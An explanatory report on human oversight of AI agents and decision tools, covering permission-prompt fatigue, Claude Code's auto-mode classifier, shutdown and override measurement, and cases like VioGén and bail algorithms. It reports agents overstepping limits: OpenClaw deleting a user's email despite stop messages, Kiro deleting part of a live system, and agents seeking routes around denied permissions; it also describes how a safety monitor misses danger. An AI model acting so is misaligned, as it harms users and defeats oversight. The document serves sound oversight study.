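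Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the text of one permission prompt changed, partway through a coding session, to a clearly dangerous command that never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits older research on security warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

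An automatic check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It is a second AI model that examines risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so developers at work may be more careful, though they may also be more hurried. The experiment also doesn't show why testers approved the command. Some may not have read it, while others may have read it and not understood it. Training in what commands do would help only the second group. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these prompts, states that no earlier research had looked at how developers understand and decide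 on individual requests as they arise.

Anthropic was measuring its own product. It benefits when users let Claude work for longer, and it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. Its March post gave a less favourable result for the automatic check, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic also warned in the post that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

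### New and experienced users

In February 2026 Anthropic published a separate analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. The interruptions partly support that interpretation, because users who had simply lost interest would probably interrupt less. Someone who has already approved an action at a prompt also has less need to interrupt it.

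The same figures could also be consistent with a good deal of inattention. The interruption rate does not show whether users stopped dangerous actions or just added a detail they had forgotten. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it well before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group. Even an attentive user can be too late, since a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it.

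The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, gives another explanation. Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product as they got to know it. From 14 August 2026, however, new sessions on most individual and team plans start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Users who have never thought about permissions will therefore now appear in the data as letting an automatic check decide.

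Some users had probably given more permission than they realised. In June 2026 about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were as broad as the fictional developer's rule for Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. An employer that relies on its developers to approve each action would need to check their settings first.

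TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* also reports that, in the February analysis, people were involved in 87% of simple tasks but only 67% of complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are hard to reconcile with close monitoring. The lower share may be unavoidable because complex tasks involve more steps, but those steps also give an agent more opportunities to go wrong unseen. Anthropic nevertheless advises against making people approve every action, saying this adds friction without necessarily improving safety.

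### Asking an agent to stop and cutting off its access

An agent may not stop when its user tells it to. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it by instant message to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer hosting it, a Mac mini.

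The account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. An OECD database entry puts the loss at hundreds of emails, although its summary is AI-generated. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she admitted a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small test inbox, and it behaved well, so she gave it her real one. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to make room for more. Her instruction to ask first may have been lost in the process.

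Yue knew she was entitled to stop the agent, saw the problem and tried to intervene at once. But her message was more text for the agent to process and, like her original instruction, could work only if the agent took it into account. Ending the program or withdrawing its access does not depend on the agent following instructions.

| What the user does | What happens if it works | What it depends on |
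|---|---|---|
| Sends a message saying "stop" | The agent changes what it does next | The agent taking in the message and following it |
| Ends the program | The agent issues no new commands | Reaching the computer it runs on, and there being no second copy |
| Withdraws its access to the mailbox | The mail service refuses its requests | Knowing which password or key it uses and how to cancel it |

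None of these brings back a deleted email, and commands that the agent has already sent may still take effect. Running to another room also takes time, during which the agent can keep acting. Many office workers could not even do that, because their employer's agents run on a server they cannot reach. They would have to call somebody in IT, and in ISACA's poll more than half of the specialists did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system.

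An employer could avoid the emergency by giving an email agent permission to read and label messages but not to delete them. The agent could not then delete anything, even if it lost track of its instructions. OpenClaw apologised afterwards and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Because that promise was also only text, it offered less protection than changing the agent's permissions would.

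Instructions still make a difference. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study of about 7,500 runs of coding agents. When researchers removed one sentence about obtaining the user's consent, the share of comparison tests in which Claude Code did more than the user asked rose from 0% to 17.1%. Employers should therefore keep such a sentence, but not rely on it to protect anything they must not lose.

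### Amazon's case against repeated approval

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology news site The Register that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compared them with nurses who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones, a problem he had discussed in a 2017 talk.

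Some of the coverage made this sound like a rejection of human oversight. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* says that large technology companies are abandoning the idea that a person can reliably police agents at speed. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* explains more carefully that Amazon wants to stop relying on human supervision where people face many approvals in quick succession, not to end it altogether. Brandwine's reported remarks rest on experience and analogy, but the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with them.

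He proposes what he calls end-to-end accountability. Each agent has its own identity, so Amazon's logs record that an agent did something on behalf of Eric, not that Eric did it. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for the result. The logs make faults easier to trace but do not prevent them. Holding that person responsible could also put an employee in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for something the agent did that they could neither foresee nor stop.

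Prevention therefore depends on permissions, which Amazon sets in three layers. Fixed rules forbid certain destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and further limits depend on the task and on what the user seems to want. Bai (2026), in *Amazon*, describes the main drawback: employees want agents with broad access because they are more useful, while security teams want narrow access. Somebody also has to maintain the rules as the work changes. The limits based on the user's intentions could fail in the same way as Anthropic's automatic check, by treating a vague request as consent.

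Agents may also look for a way around a refusal. Brandwine gave the example of an agent that has to upgrade a database and decides on deleting and recreating it. If Amazon merely denies permission, the agent looks for another way to do it, but he said that explaining the harm to live services gave "dramatically better results". But a second study that Playtech describes gave three coding agents 2,208 vague requests and found that warnings about possible consequences did not significantly reduce their tendency to go ahead when it was unclear which system the user meant. Both findings may be right, because explaining a refusal is different from warning in advance, but a company should test explanations on its own agents before relying on them.

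Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer fewer human checks. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running large numbers of agents, and that these services are worth less to customers if a person has to approve every step.

Yet Amazon itself has added human checks after failures. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* reports that in December 2025, engineers at its cloud business let an agent called Kiro make changes without human intervention. Kiro deleted and recreated part of a live system, which interrupted a service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI, but its remedies included mandatory review by a colleague and more training. In March 2026, PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over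 AI code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

These measures are compatible with Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer who reviews a finished change makes far fewer decisions than someone who approves every command. But each decision takes longer. If ten engineers each submit three changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take ten hours of senior colleagues' time each day. One long-serving employee already described the workload as "untenable", after Amazon laid off more than 30,000 people in under six months.

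## What override records and tests of staff can show

Many systems log every output that a user changes, so an organisation can easily calculate its override rate, the share of outputs that staff change or reject. The rate depends on three quantities:

r = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here r is the override rate, e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the hit rate and f is the false-override rate. The first product is the share of outputs that staff rightly override, and the second is the share they override by mistake.

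Very different reviewers can produce the same r. In the first column below, the system is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer overrides every wrong output and no correct ones. In the second, the system is wrong 20% of the time, and the reviewer overrides a random 5% of the outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs (invented figures) | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 50 | 200 |
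| Overrides in the log | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 230 |

Both logs show an override rate of 5%, but the first reviewer removes every error while the second adds 30.

An organisation that knows e can use its override rate to put limits on h and f. Each override corrects at most one error, so h is at most r ÷ e. If 20% of outputs are wrong and staff override 5%, they correct at most a quarter of the errors. The Polish counsellors' override rate of 0.58% could therefore reflect good oversight only if very few profiles were wrong. If r is higher than e, staff must be overturning some correct outputs, and f is at least (r − e) ÷ (1 − e). For example, if staff override 18% of outputs and only 10% are wrong, they overturn at least about 9% of the correct ones.

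Frequent agreement with a tool proves little unless the tool's error rate is known. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes police officers in Durham, England, who frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, and calls this a classic case of automation bias. The officers could also have agreed with the tool frequently because it was accurate.

### VioGén and RisCanvi in Spain

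Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports her partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form with her, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, concludes that VioGén does not strictly meet the AI Act's definition of AI.

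Officials said that officers accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) attributes the same figure to a 2014 study. Neither article gives the number of assessments the figure is based on. If the officials were repeating the 2014 result, their figure was ten years old.

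The system has changed since then, so the 95% figure should not be read as describing the present one. In March 2019 the police introduced a form with a second calculation, which estimates the risk of a lethal assault and can raise the risk level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled, according to a psychologist in charge of the system. The software may now make some of the increases that officers used to make by hand, which would lower the override rate even if officers were just as attentive as before. In January 2025 the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the interior ministry's security department, issued another protocol. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) describes this as a major overhaul that followed questions about the system's effectiveness.

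Even for the older system, the figure does not show whether officers changed the right scores. Eticas (2024), an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, audited VioGén from the outside after offering an internal audit that never took place. The AI Incident Database reproduces audit findings that officers raised the risk in only 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked. If so, the rate partly reflects workload rather than the quality of the scores.

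Officers have also made harmful changes to risk ratings. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who asked the Civil Guard for protection from her husband. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated", the lowest level, without further enquiries. In September 2020 Spain's National Court found against the interior ministry for failing to protect her properly. In an override log, that decision by the officers would count as an intervention, just like one that gave a woman more protection.

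It is also hard to say what e would be for VioGén. The Star reports that about 14% of women with a low score and 8% with a negligible one reported further harm. These scores were not necessarily wrong, since a score that correctly means a 14% chance of further violence will be followed by violence in 14% of cases. A judicial review examined 98 killings and found that 55 were of women with low or negligible scores. This is stronger evidence that officers needed to look beyond the score. But the psychologist in charge told Catanzaro that about one in ten thousand women who report are killed, so officers would have to raise a great many low scores to prevent one death.

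RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or otherwise behave dangerously. Staff reportedly disagree with it in about 3% of cases. That figure comes without a date or a number of assessments, so it is best treated as unconfirmed, and it leaves the same question open as VioGén's. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts (BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*).

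### When Allegheny's call workers saw wrong scores

To find out whether overrides improve decisions, researchers need an independent way to identify wrong outputs. A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool provided one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about a family, so call workers sometimes saw a miscalculated score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared both sets with the staff's decisions.

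The researchers analysed 27,575 records, one for each child in 11,802 calls, and left out calls that the law required the county to investigate. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", which meant that staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Staff still declined to investigate 34% of these cases. They declined 43% of the cases that had the label only because of the fault. Staff were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, but they still investigated more than half of those families.

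Staff responded more clearly to scores that were too low. Of the calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher and around 30% otherwise. Their judgement also matched what social workers found on visits. The social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

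The call workers could catch these errors because they had heard the call and could open the original records, where the family's history was correct. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. The researchers think a list of the facts behind a score might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded staff that they did not need to check the original records.

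The study has two main limits. The faulty scores were not randomly assigned, so the affected families may have differed from others in ways that influenced the staff. The researchers also judged a score wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, so they did not test whether staff could find cases in which the model was wrong despite having the right data.

### When bail judges overrode a working algorithm

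*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared the decisions of 62 judges with the recommendations of an algorithm that was working as intended. The judges worked in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States and decided whether to release defendants before trial. The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. It added up points for factors such as age at first arrest and pending charges, so it was not AI as the term is now used.

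In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. To see whether this helped, the researchers could not simply compare misconduct rates, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

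M is the share of released defendants who go on to commit misconduct. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. If 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would commit misconduct if released, the algorithm's rate is 17.5%. The difference, Δ, is 2.5 percentage points, so the judge's departures from the algorithm made decisions less accurate.

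Nobody knows what a defendant in jail would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everybody with a low score, so their cases come close to showing how that whole group would have behaved. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for different score limits.

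On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. But 10% did better, and they seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they placed more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges placed more on demographic factors such as race.

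The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk defendants. The better judges did not show this pattern, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar kinds of defendant, so a court manager could not have told them apart from override rates alone. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the researchers' estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges were good at overriding the algorithm. An employer with fewer cases per person has reason to be wary of ranking staff on such estimates.

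Override rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge may therefore follow a recommendation to avoid blame, which the log would still record as agreement.

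### Why the two studies reach different results

Allegheny's staff were correcting faulty data, whereas the judges were trying to improve on an algorithm that had the right data. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the first task, error detection, from the second, synergy, in which a person and an AI system together perform better than either would alone. The same people could succeed at error detection and fail at synergy. For example, Allegheny's staff might have noticed most of the faulty scores and still made worse decisions than the repaired model would have.

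The call workers also had better information for the task. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, but most judges used them badly.

The law allowed the judges only one aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Call workers, however, could accept a high score and still have a good reason not to investigate, such as a recent investigation of the same family. Researchers who treated every such decision as an error would underestimate the staff. A judge who pursued an aim outside the law, such as sparing a defendant's children, could also look less skilled at prediction than she was.

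Neither study varied information, training or time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The findings give employers a reason to check whether staff know anything that the system doesn't take into account. If they don't, more overrides will probably make decisions worse unless the system has broken down. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring tool ended up with worse hires.

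### Asking staff and watching them override

An organisation can test the earlier steps without waiting for outcomes. To check whether users know their right to intervene, it can ask them openly whether they may reject the system's output, on what grounds, and how, then compare their answers with the written rule. Asking "Did you know that you may override the score?" would give away the answer. The test should also identify staff who overestimate their powers, such as a Basque police officer who wrongly believes that she may lower a risk level.

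A user who answers every question correctly may still be unable to find the override button. The organisation can test this by giving her a case in a realistic copy of the system, telling her that the output is wrong, and timing her until the corrected result is in place. The copy must have the same permissions and approval steps as the live system. If it lets every user change a result but the live system requires a supervisor, the test will overstate how easily staff can intervene.

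Suppose that 60 users take both tests, and 42 (70%) can state their right to intervene but only 24 (40%) can complete an override in time. If the organisation chose the 60 at random from a much larger workforce, the 95% interval for the 40% figure runs from roughly 28% to 53%. A manager could safely conclude that many users cannot complete an override in time, but not that exactly 40% can. If the 60 volunteered, the true figure may lie outside that range, because volunteers may be more confident with the system than their colleagues.

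The organisation should also compare each person's two results, because the totals alone show only that between 6 and 24 users passed both tests. If all 24 who completed the override could also state the right, 18 others know the rule but need practice or a better control, and the remaining 18 need to learn that the right exists. If only 6 passed both, 18 people can work the control without knowing the rule properly, and might use it when they should not.

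The result also doesn't mean that staff would correct 40% of wrong outputs at work. In the test, they were told which output was wrong, and nobody minded when they changed it. At work, they would first have to notice the error, possibly at the end of a long shift, and might expect trouble from a manager for changing it.

Suppose the organisation then simplifies the control, tests another 60 users, and finds that 33 succeed, or 55%. The improvement of 15 percentage points has an interval of roughly −3 to +33, so it could still be due to chance. Testing the same people twice would give a more precise comparison, but some would improve just because they had practised.

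### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that the employer deliberately places among ordinary cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. This measures whether reviewers can recognise errors, which the two previous tests leave out. Employers have to measure this for their own systems, because the share of errors that reviewers catch in experiments varies widely with the task and the reviewer's experience.

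Airport baggage screening is the established example. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, she sees a message that the threat was artificial. If she lets the bag through, the software shows her what she missed. She gets practice and feedback during her normal work, and the airport learns how often staff detect such objects. The method carries over to AI oversight, but airports' hit rates do not, because screeners look for weapons themselves rather than check an AI system's verdict. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command in a permission prompt worked in much the same way.

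A benefits office could test a clerk with an application that the system appears to have wrongly refused. The claimant must be fictional, or the office must have a reliable way to stop the refusal from taking effect. The office should also measure how many correct outputs the clerk overrides.

The test covers only the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. If every seeded error is a miscalculated income, clerks may become good at checking income and no better at spotting a misread medical certificate. Frequent seeding also makes errors more common than they really are, which may keep staff unusually alert. Judging one person takes many seeded errors. A clerk who catches 12 out of 20 has a hit rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. Combining the results of a whole office gives a more useful figure, and staff have less reason to fear it than an individual score.

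### Timed shutdown drills

A shutdown drill tests whether staff can stop the system and carry on safely without it. An observer introduces a simulated fault and records when staff notice it, when they decide to stop the system, when it actually stops, and when everyone who relies on its outputs knows. The last of these matters because at Kenwood High School the reviewers cancelled the alert promptly but the principal did not know. At Knight Capital, a drill would probably have shown that there was no procedure for disconnecting the router. Only 12% of the specialists in ISACA's poll said their organisation had a process for shutdown or override and tested it regularly.

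An announced drill cannot measure how long staff take to notice a fault. A drill on a Tuesday morning also reveals little about a Sunday night, when the only person with the right password may be asleep. An unannounced drill could use a copy of the system, but staff who realise it is a copy will not have to decide whether the fault justifies interrupting real work. A drill that stops the live system tests that decision too, but it causes some disruption, and the system may not restart properly.

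A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff can stop the system in time. If they succeed in five drills out of five, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. After ten successes out of ten, the limit is about 26%. Each failed drill gives the organisation something specific to fix, such as a missing phone number or an expired password.

### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

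The tests above use artificial cases. To learn what happens in real ones, an organisation can take a random sample of past decisions and have independent experts decide them again. The sample needs to include decisions in which staff accepted the AI's output, because those contain the errors that staff missed.

Suppose staff handled 10,000 outputs and overrode 500. The organisation has experts audit 200 of the overrides and 200 of the agreements. They find that 150 of the overrides were right and that 10 of the agreements left a wrong output in place.

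| | Overrides | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 500 | 9,500 |
| Cases audited | 200 | 200 |
| Outputs that the experts judged wrong | 150 (75%) | 10 (5%) |
| Estimated wrong outputs in all cases | 375 | 475 |

An audit of the overrides alone would have found staff right three times out of four. Checking the agreements as well shows that the system produced about 850 wrong outputs and staff corrected 375 of them, a hit rate of 44%. Staff also overturned 125 of the 9,150 correct outputs, a false-override rate of 1.4%. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on just ten missed errors found in 200 agreements. The share of agreements that are wrong could be from 2.4% to 9%, which puts the hit rate between about 30% and 62%. The organisation should therefore put most of any extra effort into checking agreements.

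Experts can share the staff's blind spots, particularly if they see the system's output before they decide, so they should judge the case before learning what the system or the reviewer concluded. Some files will not contain the fact that would have changed the decision. Catanzaro describes a woman who reported her husband's threats to the police in 2018 and had recordings of them. The officer's VioGén report rated the risk as low, and seven months later the husband killed their two daughters. An auditor who saw only the completed form might have agreed with the rating.

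It may never become clear whether a prediction was right. Nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a county that does not investigate a family may never learn whether the children were safe. An audit of such decisions can check whether the reviewer considered the relevant facts, but it can measure how often reviewers were right only with methods like those of Angelova and colleagues, which need many cases and something close to random assignment.

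The auditor also needs to know whether the reviewer could have changed the result. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) argues that many organisations can show that somebody overrode a recommendation but not what that person saw. Another participant, Royce Priem, adds that the system has to record at the time whether the decision was still reversible, because nobody can reconstruct this later. These are individuals' opinions, and Phiri promotes her own framework for such records. But reversibility affects how an auditor should classify a reviewer's agreement with a recommendation. If the benefits office had already sent the refusal letter when the clerk opened the file, her click on "accept" does not show that she missed the error.
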